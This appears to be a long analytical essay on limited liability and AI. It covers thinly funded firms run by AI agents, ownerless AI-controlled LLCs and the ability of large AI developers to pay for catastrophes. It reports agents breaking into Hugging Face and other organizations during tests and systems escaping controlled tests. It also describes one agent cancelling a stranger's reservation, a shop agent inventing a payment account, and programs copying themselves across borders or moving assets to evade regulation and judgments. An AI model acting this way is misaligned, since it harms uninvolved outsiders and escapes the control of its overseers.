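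LTL filed again about two hours after the dismissal took effect, with less generous backing from the group and an offer of $8.9 billion over 25 years. A judge dismissed that case too in July 2023, finding that LTL could still pay. In September 2024, another subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed in Texas with an offer of roughly the same size. The judge rejected the plan in March 2025 because of irregularities in the claimants' vote and because it would have released companies outside the bankruptcy from claims without proper consent. Johnson & Johnson then said it would fight the claims in the ordinary courts. In December 2025, a Baltimore jury awarded one woman more than $1.5 billion, and the company said it would appeal.

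The objection to the releases followed a June 2024 Supreme Court decision on Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, had taken about $11 billion out of the company before it went bankrupt. They offered to return part of the money in exchange for protection from lawsuits. The Court ruled that, outside asbestos cases, a bankruptcy plan cannot end claims against people who are not themselves bankrupt without the claimants' consent. Owners can therefore no longer use their company's bankruptcy to force unwilling victims to accept a settlement that protects the owners' wealth.

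Results depend on where a company files for bankruptcy. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of building products, moved its asbestos claims into a subsidiary called Bestwall, which filed in North Carolina in 2017. The appeals court there makes it harder to dismiss a bankruptcy case for lack of good faith, and Bestwall was still in bankruptcy eight years later. During that time, an injunction stopped asbestos claimants from suing Georgia-Pacific.

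### How many firms do this

A court decision can show that owners used a method and whether judges allowed it, but not how common the method is, because many disputes never reach a judgment.

LoPucki argued that judgment proofing was spreading to large companies. He compared liability to a poker game in which players can win without putting chips in the pot. Wealthy companies had left their assets exposed mainly because shielding them took elaborate legal structures and a great deal of record keeping, and computers were making the records cheap to keep. His extreme example was Exxon selling all its assets to separate companies, leasing them back and paying the proceeds to its shareholders. Exxon could keep operating but would own nothing that a victim could take.

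Schwarcz answered in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* (1999) that selling assets does not make a company judgment proof, because the buyer pays for them. Exxon would become judgment proof only when it paid out the cash, which would bring taxes, bad publicity and possible personal or criminal liability for those involved. An unrelated buyer that knowingly helped would also take on risks, with little to gain. Schwarcz thought transfers within a corporate group were more tempting, because only the group as a whole has to benefit, but he considered existing law adequate to control them.

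Financial data on large companies also count against LoPucki's prediction. White, in *Corporate judgment proofing* (1998), examined secured debt, insurance and the ratio of assets to liabilities at almost all American public companies, and called LoPucki's account "fictional". Listokin, in *Is Secured Debt Used to Redistribute Value from Tort Claimants in Bankruptcy* (2008), tested the borrowing method on public companies facing very large tort claims, which had the strongest reason to use it, and found that they had less secured debt than similar companies. Asbestos manufacturers a year away from bankruptcy had considerably less than the average company at that stage.

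Listokin's result is good evidence that large companies did not use secured loans to keep assets from their victims. It does not rule out other methods, such as keeping dangerous work in a subsidiary, which a company can do with little secured debt. Schwarcz accepted that such structures were widespread but denied that limiting liability was the main reason for them. The motive is hard to establish because a company that wants simpler accounts and one that wants to shelter its assets may choose the same structure.

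Both data sets cover public companies, but Carlton's companies were small and private. White set private companies aside because he thought few of them could cause enough harm to create a significant social problem. His reassuring figures would not apply to a small private firm whose AI agents could do as much damage as a large company.

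## Firms run by AI agents with little capital

A small private company that rents AI agents can take on a great deal of work with very little capital. If the agents cause a catastrophe, limited liability can reduce the owner's loss to an amount that barely matters to them. The main exception is the owner's personal liability for their own negligence, which is a real threat only to owners who have other wealth and who helped deploy or supervise the agents.

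### More harm for each dollar at stake

A conventional business needs more capital as it grows, because it has to hire people, rent space and buy equipment. The money tied up in these gives its owners something to lose. A business that runs on software can take on another thousand customers by running more copies of the same program. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) thought that a program simple enough to manage a chain of vending machines could run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars. He estimated that a machine able to run something like IBM's Watson, then a leading AI system, would cost $500,000 to $1 million, and he expected the price to fall. Companies can now rent far more capable models and pay only for what they use.

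*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) describes the problem in one industry. Early-stage companies with limited funds offer automated legal help to thousands of people, and a systematic error could cost those people many times what such a company owns. In an invented example, a law office has ten lawyers with 100 clients each. If one misreads a filing deadline, up to 100 clients lose $5,000 each, for a total of up to $500,000. An AI service with 10,000 clients would make the same mistake in every case of that type. If 2,000 clients had such a case, they would lose $10 million. A company with $200,000 in assets could pay 2% of that.

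These victims are customers, who could in principle have chosen a safer service. Amir and colleagues doubted that customers could judge a service's safety, because people turn to such services when they cannot afford a lawyer, and many providers disclaim liability in terms few users understand. Outsiders harmed by a service have not agreed to its terms, but they had no chance to choose a safer service.

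### One hundred companies

Suppose an owner has $10 million to invest in 100 operations run by AI agents. Each operation has a 0.1% chance every year of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders, independently of the others. The total expected harm is $100 million a year. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true probability for any real business.

If one company runs all 100 operations, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 9.5%. Any accident would wipe out the company, so the owner's expected loss is about $950,000 a year. If the owner instead sets up 100 companies with $100,000 each, an accident destroys only one of them. The owner's expected loss falls to $10,000 a year, and the victims of an accident can collect $100,000, or 0.01% of their loss.

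| Arrangement | Owner's expected yearly loss | Yearly value to the owner of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Owner pays for all harm | $100 million | $50 million |
| One company with $10 million | about $950,000 | about $460,000 |
| 100 companies with $100,000 each | $10,000 | $5,000 |

In the supervision model, an owner pays for a safeguard only up to the reduction in its own expected loss. For each of the 100 companies, the owner would spend at most $50 a year to halve the risk, although halving it would save outsiders $500,000 a year.

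The owner's expected loss also stops growing with the business. If the same $10 million funded 1,000 companies with $10,000 each, the expected harm would rise to $1 billion a year, but the owner would still expect to lose $10,000.

Forming the companies costs little by comparison. In 2018, LoPucki reported that some places would form a company for as little as $70, and that Delaware would do it within an hour for $1,000. Annual fees, accounts and tax returns would add to that, but dividing the business would pay as long as each company cost less than about $9,400 a year to maintain. Owners could divide businesses this way long before AI, as Carlton's taxi fleet showed. But a conventional owner who wants 100 separate firms must either find managers for them, which takes time and risks choosing badly, or run them all personally. LoPucki noted that one person's control of every company gives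 a court a reason to disregard their separateness. An owner who uses AI agents doesn't have to recruit managers, and each copy of the software behaves like the original.

The owner in the example still controls all 100 companies, even if agents do the work. If a court treated them as one business, as the majority in *Walkovszky* was willing to do if the facts supported it, victims could collect from all of them. The owner's expected loss would return to about $950,000, which is still less than 1% of the expected harm.

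Dividing the business helps the owner only against accidents that happen to one company at a time, and copies of the same agent share the same faults, so their accidents may not be independent. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a single fault makes all 100 operations fail in the same year. The expected harm is still $100 million, but the owner would lose either the whole $10 million or nothing, and would expect to lose $10,000 a year whether or not the business was divided.

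The owner may also lose more than the failed company. After the first accident, the firm that supplies the model might cut off the other 99 companies, or customers might leave. If the whole group's future profits were worth $50 million to the owner, a 9.5% annual chance of losing them would be an expected loss of almost $5 million a year. An owner who could switch to another supplier and trade under another name would expect to lose much less.

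### No employee to sue or prosecute

Limited liability does not excuse anyone from paying for their own wrongs, so the victim of a careless employee can usually sue that employee as well as the company, as Walkovszky did. If an AI agent causes the harm, there may be no employee at fault to sue.

This costs victims little money, because few employees could pay more than a tiny part of a large judgment. The bigger effect is on deterrence. Suppose each of the 100 companies had a human operator who would pay $200,000 to avoid the prison term for a reckless accident. The operator would have twice as much at stake as the company, so replacing the operators with agents would remove two-thirds of what the people in the business could lose.

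LoPucki made a similar argument about companies that no human controls. A government can threaten to jail a human controller, and the controller's colleagues, friends and relatives can apply pressure too. A person who plans an attack risks being killed in it, while a program risks only the resources it spends. The program will also feel no sympathy for the people it harms unless its makers build in something equivalent.

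Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objected that governments rarely punish the people who run today's lawbreaking companies, so those people are already almost immune. The post gave no figures. The objection is strongest for large companies, where many managers share in a decision and prosecutors struggle to show who was responsible. In a small firm, one person often did the act and is easy to identify. Small firms are also where an owner could most easily replace everyone with agents.

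Agents can also make it harder to convict the owner. A conviction for fraud, for example, requires proof that a person intended to deceive. LoPucki described someone who gives a program a general goal, such as maximizing financial returns, and lets it choose the method. If the program commits a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the person intended it, though they might still bring a lesser charge of recklessness.

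### What owners and users still have to answer for

The company cannot escape liability by blaming its software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so the user is liable for a malfunction as with any other tool. Shawn Bayern drew on this passage in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017). In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis went further and argued that an algorithm's conduct should count as the corporation's own, because the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it, just as it does with its employees.

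Courts and legislatures have begun to reject the defense that an AI system is responsible for the harm it causes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

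Victims may also be able to sue the firm that made the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claim that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used the software, and in May 2025 she let the age discrimination claims proceed as a nationwide collective action. The same month, a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide could bring product liability claims over the app's design. The parties later agreed to settle. In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive will make software producers liable, without proof of fault, for injury and property damage from defective products put on the market after December 9, 2026. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a separate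 proposal on AI liability.

A commentary in the National Law Review, written after AI systems from several developers broke out of controlled tests in the summer of 2026, reached a similar conclusion. It argued that companies cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to a system's autonomy, because people chose its goal, its access and how much freedom it had. It also warned that responsibility fragments when one company develops a system, another evaluates it and a third deploys it.

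These rules determine who owes the damages, but they do not ensure that the debtor can pay. If each of the 100 companies deploys its own agents, attributing an agent's acts to its deployer produces a judgment against a company with $100,000. California's statute has the same limit because it stops a company from blaming the software but does not add to the company's assets. A claim against the developer could bring in far more money, but the victim would have to show that the developer was at fault or that its product was defective.

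Victims can reach the owner's other wealth by showing that the owner was personally careless. An individual who chose the agents, set their permissions and ignored warnings may be liable for that conduct even if a company formally employed the agents. Suppose the owner of the 100 companies has $40 million outside them, and that after any accident there is a 25% chance that a court will find the owner personally negligent. That adds about $1 million a year to the owner's expected loss, which is a hundred times what the owner expects to lose through the companies but only about 1% of the expected harm.

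Negligence also affects which precautions the owner pays for. Weil wrote in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that negligence was the only clearly available route to liability for AI developers in the United States, and that courts ask narrow questions under it. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expected developers who follow standard practice to escape liability even if they know that the standard safeguards are weak. If courts judge the owner the same way, the owner would pay up to about $1 million a year for precautions that courts accept as reasonable care, but very little for better ones that courts do not yet expect.

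Some owners would escape even this. An owner with no wealth outside the companies has nothing more to lose, and a court could not find a passive investor careless if they had no part in running the agents. Wealthy owners also have a reason not to supervise the agents closely, since doing so could make them liable. Parent companies have had the same reason to stay out of running their subsidiaries' plants since *Bestfoods*.

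### Companies without human owners

Some lawyers think that a company could have no human owners. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) described a way to do this with an American limited liability company, or LLC. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner. The founder then adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which commits it to act as a program decides. Finally, the founder transfers the computers and software to the company and withdraws. The program can now own property and sign contracts in the company's name, and nobody inside the company can overrule it. Outsiders can still sue the company.

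Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, objected that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left. New York's statute, for instance, defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons". Bayern replied that this definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that another section of the statute lets an LLC without members continue in some situations. He added that the method needs to work in only one state, because other states generally apply the chartering state's law to a company's internal affairs.

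LoPucki doubted the version without members but accepted a variant in which the founder forms two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other and withdraws from both. Each company then has the member the statute requires, but no human member. He also tested whether a Delaware corporation needs human directors by forming one with no board, managed by an LLC, and the state granted the charter. Bayern, Burri and colleagues explored similar structures under German, Swiss and British law in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*.

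An owner can get much the same result without removing the humans. Bayern imagined an LLC with 1,000 members chosen almost at random, each paid a small sum to join. Any change would need the agreement of 990 members, but 20 would have promised in advance to vote no. At most 980 could then vote for a change, so the program's instructions would stand. According to a 2019 post on Oxford Law Blogs, one cooperating human owner is enough, since everyone accepts that an LLC may have a single member.

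Bayern concluded from this that ownerless companies add few new dangers. LoPucki thought they add many, because a cooperating human can still give up or go to prison. He also argued that programs could escape regulation by spreading copies of themselves across borders. In his example, ten jurisdictions are each 90% likely to ban companies controlled by algorithms, so if a program has a copy in each, one copy will survive on average. The chance that at least one survives is about 65% if the decisions are independent.

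Giving up ownership does little for someone who wants only to limit financial losses. The owner of the 100 companies already expects to lose just $10,000 a year through them, and avoiding that loss would mean giving up the profits. The benefit would be escaping personal liability for supervising the agents. LoPucki listed liability avoidance among five motives for launching such companies, along with terrorism, benefits for a person or cause, having an impact on the world, and curiosity. A founder could keep some of the profits without owning shares by programming the company to send back its spare money. Even after giving up ownership, the founder might still be liable for having launched the company carelessly.

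Some countries restrict AI control of companies more than others. LoPucki cited a German rule under which shareholders who deliberately or through gross negligence let someone barred from serving as a director manage the company are liable to it for the resulting damage. Victims would benefit through their claims against the company. American states seem less likely to notice an ownerless company. Operating agreements are private, as Bayern pointed out, and a founder could give the state a false name for a member.

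Once the founder has gone, the company's caution depends on its program. If the program aims to increase the company's funds, it faces the same incentives as Shavell's injurer. If it has another goal and needs money only as a means, even the loss of everything in the company may not deter it. According to a 2016 post on Oxford Law Blogs, the programmers might then be the only people with real influence over the company, and company law has few rules about programmers.

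### AI systems as defendants

Another proposal is to give the AI system itself something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argued that the law should let highly capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. Their main purpose was to prevent violent conflict between humans and AI systems whose goals differ from ours. At present an AI system is property that its owner can delete at any time, and a system that expects to be shut down anyway has little reason to fear a further penalty. If a system owned money and could trade, courts could punish it for breaking the law by taking some of its money or barring it from certain transactions, and could match the penalty to the offense.

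AI systems would need legal duties as well as these rights before anyone could sue them for damages. Salib and Goldstein suggested several, including duties not to improve their own capabilities without human oversight and not to invest in weapons or political influence. They compared this combination of rights and duties to the position of corporations, which can own property and must obey the law.

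In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, an agent with no wages or savings takes no care, so letting AI systems own assets and be sued would give them a reason to take care. But an AI system with savings of $50,000 could lose no more than that, so it could still be judgment proof. It might also transfer its savings to copies of itself before a court could reach them. Courts would still have to keep the owner fully liable so that the owner had a reason to supervise the system.

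Future trade could give an AI system more to lose, much as future profits do for a company. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each peaceful exchange is worth 3 to each side, and a successful attack is worth 5,000. After 1,667 exchanges, trade has brought in more than an attack would. The model leaves out discounting, the lower value people put on later gains. Salib and Goldstein wrote that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that holds only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 5,000 in total, and with a steeper discount trade is never worth as much as the attack. For trade to be worth more, an AI system that traded daily would have to value gains a year away at about 80% of today's or more, and one that traded monthly at more than 99%. The model's numbers are only illustrative,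 but how much an AI system had to lose would depend partly on its patience and on how often it traded.

Salib and Goldstein conceded that AI systems could use these rights to gather resources and become more dangerous, but argued that the rights would still reduce the risk on balance for systems that are strong enough to threaten people but not strong enough to attack without suffering losses. Brensing (2026) made a narrower proposal of limited legal personhood, in which AI systems would act through a two-tier company structure. This would make it clear whom to sue, but victims could still collect no more than someone had put into the structure. Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have passed laws against AI personhood.

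### Businesses that agents have run

The best-known trials of agents running businesses have been very small. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while Andon's staff did the physical work. According to Anthropic's account, *Project Vend* (June 2025), the model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

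Anthropic's second report, from December 2025, described newer models that lost money much less often but still made legal mistakes. The agent offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and was ready to agree to a contract for future delivery of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans onion futures. The *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar machine in its newsroom that month, and its journalists talked the agent into giving away most of its inventory, leaving it more than $1,000 in debt. These models are now out of date, so their losses are weak evidence about what current agents could do.

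Some conventional companies also use AI agents. Icecat, a company listed on the Dutch exchange NPEX, has an AI board member, Elsa Frozenbrain, that is also its chief AI officer, according to the National Law Review.

More worrying evidence comes from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The National Law Review also mentioned a system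 that canceled a stranger's reservation to move its user up a waiting list.

The victims of these incidents were outsiders who had agreed to nothing, as in the 100-company example, but the agents that attacked them belonged to developers with billions of dollars and human staff to investigate afterward. In the shop trials, the owner had put in very little money, but the agents had no access to anything that could cause a large loss, and a wealthy company backed them. None of these cases combined a thinly funded owner with agents able to do catastrophic harm. The break-ins make that combination easier to imagine, but they provide no basis for the example's 0.1% figure, and the companies whose agents broke in had far more than $100,000 to lose.

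## What the largest AI developers stand to lose

OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for accidents thousands of times larger than one that would bankrupt a thinly funded firm. Limited liability would reduce what their owners lose only if the damages exceeded what the company could pay.

### Trout's $20 billion test

In December 2025, Trout asked whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt each of the leading developers. He chose the figure because he thought it was the most liability cover any company could buy from private insurers, not as a prediction of what an AI accident would cost. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, run to a few billion dollars, and a company that combines several might reach the low tens of billions.

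Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay a large judgment. In mid-2025, each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a market value in the low trillions. Many start-ups probably could not. Investors valued Imbue at about $1 billion, Mistral at $6 billion and Scale AI at $13 billion, but most of that value lay in software, brands and staff, which a bankruptcy court cannot easily turn into cash. Staff can also leave, and California does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. A start-up could lose much of its value in the same way just when its victims were seeking compensation.

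Trout was unsure whether Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, or OpenAI, valued at $300 billion but losing billions of dollars a year, could pay $20 billion in damages. Either might have raised the money from investors after a disaster, but the investors might also have rushed to sell. He thought xAI was safer, partly because Elon Musk, whose fortune was about $374 billion, backed it. Limited liability weakens that argument because Musk would not owe xAI's debts. He would have a financial reason to rescue the company only if it was worth more than the damages. Since xAI was worth about $80 billion, it could make sense for him to pay $20 billion to save it, but not $100 billion.

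Trout expected the start-ups to end up "very judgment-proof or not at all", and their finances have changed quickly since he wrote. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. In it, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warned that AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that criminals could use its models for cyberattacks or to develop weapons.

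Anthropic said that no single insurer, and perhaps not all insurers together, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to the National Law Review, the company also said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Victims of a large accident might therefore have to rely on the company's own money.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the prospectus covers harm to other people only where it could cost Anthropic. He wanted the company to publish a second statement about the risks to the public. His complaint closely fits the theory that harm beyond what a company can pay is not a risk to its shareholders.

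On September 30, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It owed $6.2 billion on notes held by Amazon. About $94 billion of its $104 billion net loss over nine months was an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the cost of those notes rose on paper with the company's value. Its operating loss was about $1.3 billion.

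Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its debt. It has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within a year. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes another $150–175 billion of possible payments not included in the $895 billion.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the range it had first proposed, and they began trading the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most on record for a first public offering. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of that, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and existing shareholders received the rest. Six technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Adding Anthropic's proceeds from both sales to the September figures gives it about $237 billion, before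 fees and whatever it has spent since.

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it has promised to employees and others (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

OpenAI had not gone public by then. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026), a Turkish report that relied on CNBC, put OpenAI's offering in 2027. OpenAI could have begun the process without announcing it, since companies may first submit a confidential draft. Anthropic did so almost five months before its public filing.

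### The test at $100 billion and $1 trillion

A harm of $20 billion would now take about 8% of Anthropic's money. The answers change as the harm grows.

| Company | Resources | $20 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $237 billion in cash and investments, shares worth $1.1 trillion | Could pay | Could pay | Almost certainly could not |
| SpaceX, which now includes xAI, June 2026 | Raised $85.7 billion, valued at $1.77 trillion | Could pay | Probably could pay | Very unlikely |
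| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, mid-2025 | Net assets in the hundreds of billions each, market value in the low trillions | Could pay | Could pay | Doubtful |
| Imbue, Mistral and Scale AI, mid-2025 | Valued at $1–13 billion | Could not | Could not | Could not |

It is harder to tell whether a $20 billion loss would threaten OpenAI, because Trout's figures for it are from 2025 and, unlike Anthropic, it has not had to publish its accounts. If its value has grown anything like Anthropic's, a loss of that size would no longer threaten it.

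The table compares each harm with the resources of a whole corporate group, but courts might not be able to reach all of those resources. The company that owes the damages may be a subsidiary with few assets, and since *Bestfoods* a parent that stays out of its subsidiary's operations has been fairly safe from liability.

Anthropic could pay $100 billion with about two-fifths of its money, although it would then have less for its computing bills. A $1 trillion liability would be much harder to pay, even though the company is worth $1.1 trillion and its shareholders would, on paper, keep $100 billion. Anthropic would have to raise about $763 billion, more than nine times what it raised in the largest public offering in history, by selling shares just after causing a catastrophe.

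The computing contracts would make this harder. At its third-quarter rate of $17 billion, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, roughly what it owes under those contracts over the next twelve months. If half its customers left after an accident, it would lose about $34 billion a year in revenue and still owe most of the computing bill. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owed about $450 billion under cloud agreements and could not cancel most of them.

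In a bankruptcy, the cloud companies would claim damages for the broken contracts, and their claims would generally rank equally with the victims'. Suppose Anthropic failed with $237 billion left to pay creditors, owing victims $1 trillion and suppliers $300 billion. The victims would collect about 18 cents on the dollar, compared with 24 cents if the suppliers were owed nothing.

Friedman (2025) argued in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no AI company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic could now cover the cost of Katrina out of its cash and investments, but the cost of the pandemic is about fourteen times the value of all its shares.

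### Does a high share price make owners careful?

Anthropic's shareholders have $1.1 trillion to lose, so they have a strong reason to prevent a $100 billion accident. In Shavell's model, owners who can pay for the whole harm take proper care, so a high valuation removes the judgment-proof problem for accidents of that size but only reduces it for much larger harms. A safeguard that cut the chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save society $16 billion on average, but would save the shareholders only about $1.1 billion.

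Those shareholders are used to large swings in the price. On the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened about 34% above the offer price, and later that day Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) put the gain at about 18%. That drop took roughly $180 billion off the company's value without any accident. A $100 billion liability would be serious, but shareholders might notice it less than an ordinary shift in sentiment about AI.

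The price also depends heavily on growth. At $83 a share, investors valued Anthropic at about 31 times its revenue over the previous twelve months, close to the ratio of about 30 that Trout calculated when the company was worth $60 billion. A delay for extra testing would reduce growth immediately, while a catastrophe might never happen. A higher price therefore gives owners more to lose both from an accident and from slowing down.

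Most of Anthropic's shareholders could not force the company to be cautious even if they wanted to. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a company they own, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. This gives its managers more freedom to be careful than managers have in the models, where owners care only about money. But Delaware law does not let the people affected sue to enforce that duty, and the duty does not increase what Anthropic could pay them.

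The founders, who have the most reason to fear losing the company, generally cannot sell shares for up to a year after the offering. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of theirs from the first day. After a sale, the seller keeps the proceeds even if an accident makes the shares worthless, and victims cannot claim that money.

Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares. They would lose the value of those shares if Anthropic failed, but victims would ordinarily have no claim on either company's other assets.

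Investors bought the shares despite more than 90 pages of warnings. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cited reports that orders were six times the number of shares available. Investors may have thought a catastrophe unlikely. But the price they were willing to pay does not show how they weighed harm to outsiders, because someone who buys at $83 a share can lose at most $83 a share, whether an accident costs $2 trillion or $20 trillion.

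### Capped liability or the race for market share

Researchers disagree about why developers might spend too little on safety. Friedman ranked the judgment-proof problem as the leading cause. According to Trout, Weil also treated it as the industry's main distortion, and Trout did the same in his earlier work. Trout later concluded, to his surprise, that the race for market share and the neglect of rare risks did at least as much damage.

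As part of his case, he asked readers whether Altman and Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He expected most people to say no. They would probably be right, because companies worth $80 billion and $300 billion already had more than $20 billion to lose, so the cash requirement would have added little to their reasons for care. But the thought experiment does not show how their owners would behave if they had to pay for a $16 trillion harm.

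The race argument has more support. In 2025, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its yearly revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which makes sense only if they expected the winners to take a huge market. OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, which exceeded its revenue. The companies' leaders also talk as if the future of humanity depends on who builds the most capable systems first. Trout thought it didn't matter whether they were right, because they appear to believe it and act on it.

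Competition encourages some kinds of safety work. Trout expected developers to work hard to stop chatbots from inventing facts, because customers dislike it and the company that solved the problem would gain an advantage. Preventing a rare disaster that would mostly harm outsiders wins few customers. As evidence that developers neglect such risks, he cited news stories about companies that rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% said safety research should be given more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout took this as a sign that catastrophic risks were especially neglected.

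None of this evidence separates the two explanations, because an owner whose losses are capped would also pay for the safety that customers want and neglect the safety that protects outsiders. A better comparison, which Trout did not make, would be between companies that face the same competition but have very different assets. If Alphabet neglected a $20 billion risk as much as a small start-up did, the cap could not be the reason, because Alphabet would have to pay in full.

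The two problems also interact. Suppose a delay for more testing would lower the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. The delay would cost Anthropic's shareholders $55 billion, or 5% of the company's value, because customers would move to rivals. Without rivals, it would cost $3 billion.

| Shareholders' situation | Harm of $1 trillion | Harm of $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals, and losses capped at $1.1 trillion | No delay | No delay |
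| Rivals, but shareholders owe the full harm | No delay | Delay |
| No rivals, and losses capped at $1.1 trillion | Delay | Delay |

For the smaller harm, the delay saves an expected $5 billion, and shareholders would count all of it with or without the cap. They refuse the delay because it would cost them $55 billion. Most of that money would go to rivals, so the delay might still be good for society. For the larger harm, the delay saves an expected $80 billion, but with the cap, shareholders count only $5.5 billion of it.

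In this example, ending the race does more than ending the cap. A start-up worth $1 billion, however, would gain only $5 million from the same reduction in risk, so it would refuse any delay that cost more than that, even with no competitors. Trout's conclusion therefore fits the richest companies and the harms they could pay for. Friedman's argument matters more for small companies and for harms too large for anyone to pay for. Friedman also wrote that the race made the judgment-proof problem worse.

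Anthropic's filing gives Trout some support. Anthropic could easily pay $20 billion, yet it warned that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it used its own models to build better ones, and concludes that the company would not slow down alone. However, companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning about testing does not show that Anthropic tests too little.

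On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. In September he had asked the whole industry to slow down, which would reduce what any one company loses by waiting.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a liability case

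The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the closest a leading developer has publicly come to the accident Trout worried about, in which an AI system harms outsiders during testing. OpenAI was running its own agents in its own evaluation, so a claim against it would avoid the usual argument over whether to blame the company that built the system or the one that used it. It is unclear whether Hugging Face has made a claim or whether OpenAI has paid it anything.

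The main legal question would probably be whether OpenAI took reasonable care to isolate the agents. Hugging Face might also struggle to recover all its losses, because American courts often refuse damages for negligence that causes only financial harm, regardless of how much money the defendant has.

OpenAI's ability to pay would hardly matter. Suppose the break-in cost Hugging Face $50 million, or 1/6,000 of OpenAI's 2025 valuation. If courts made OpenAI pay for every such incident, it would have good reason to prevent them, but the cap on its owners' losses would affect its decisions only if the same attack hit thousands of companies. At $50 million each, 10,000 victims would lose $500 billion, more than OpenAI's 2025 valuation. The intrusion is better evidence that agents can escape a test than evidence of how judgment-proof OpenAI is.

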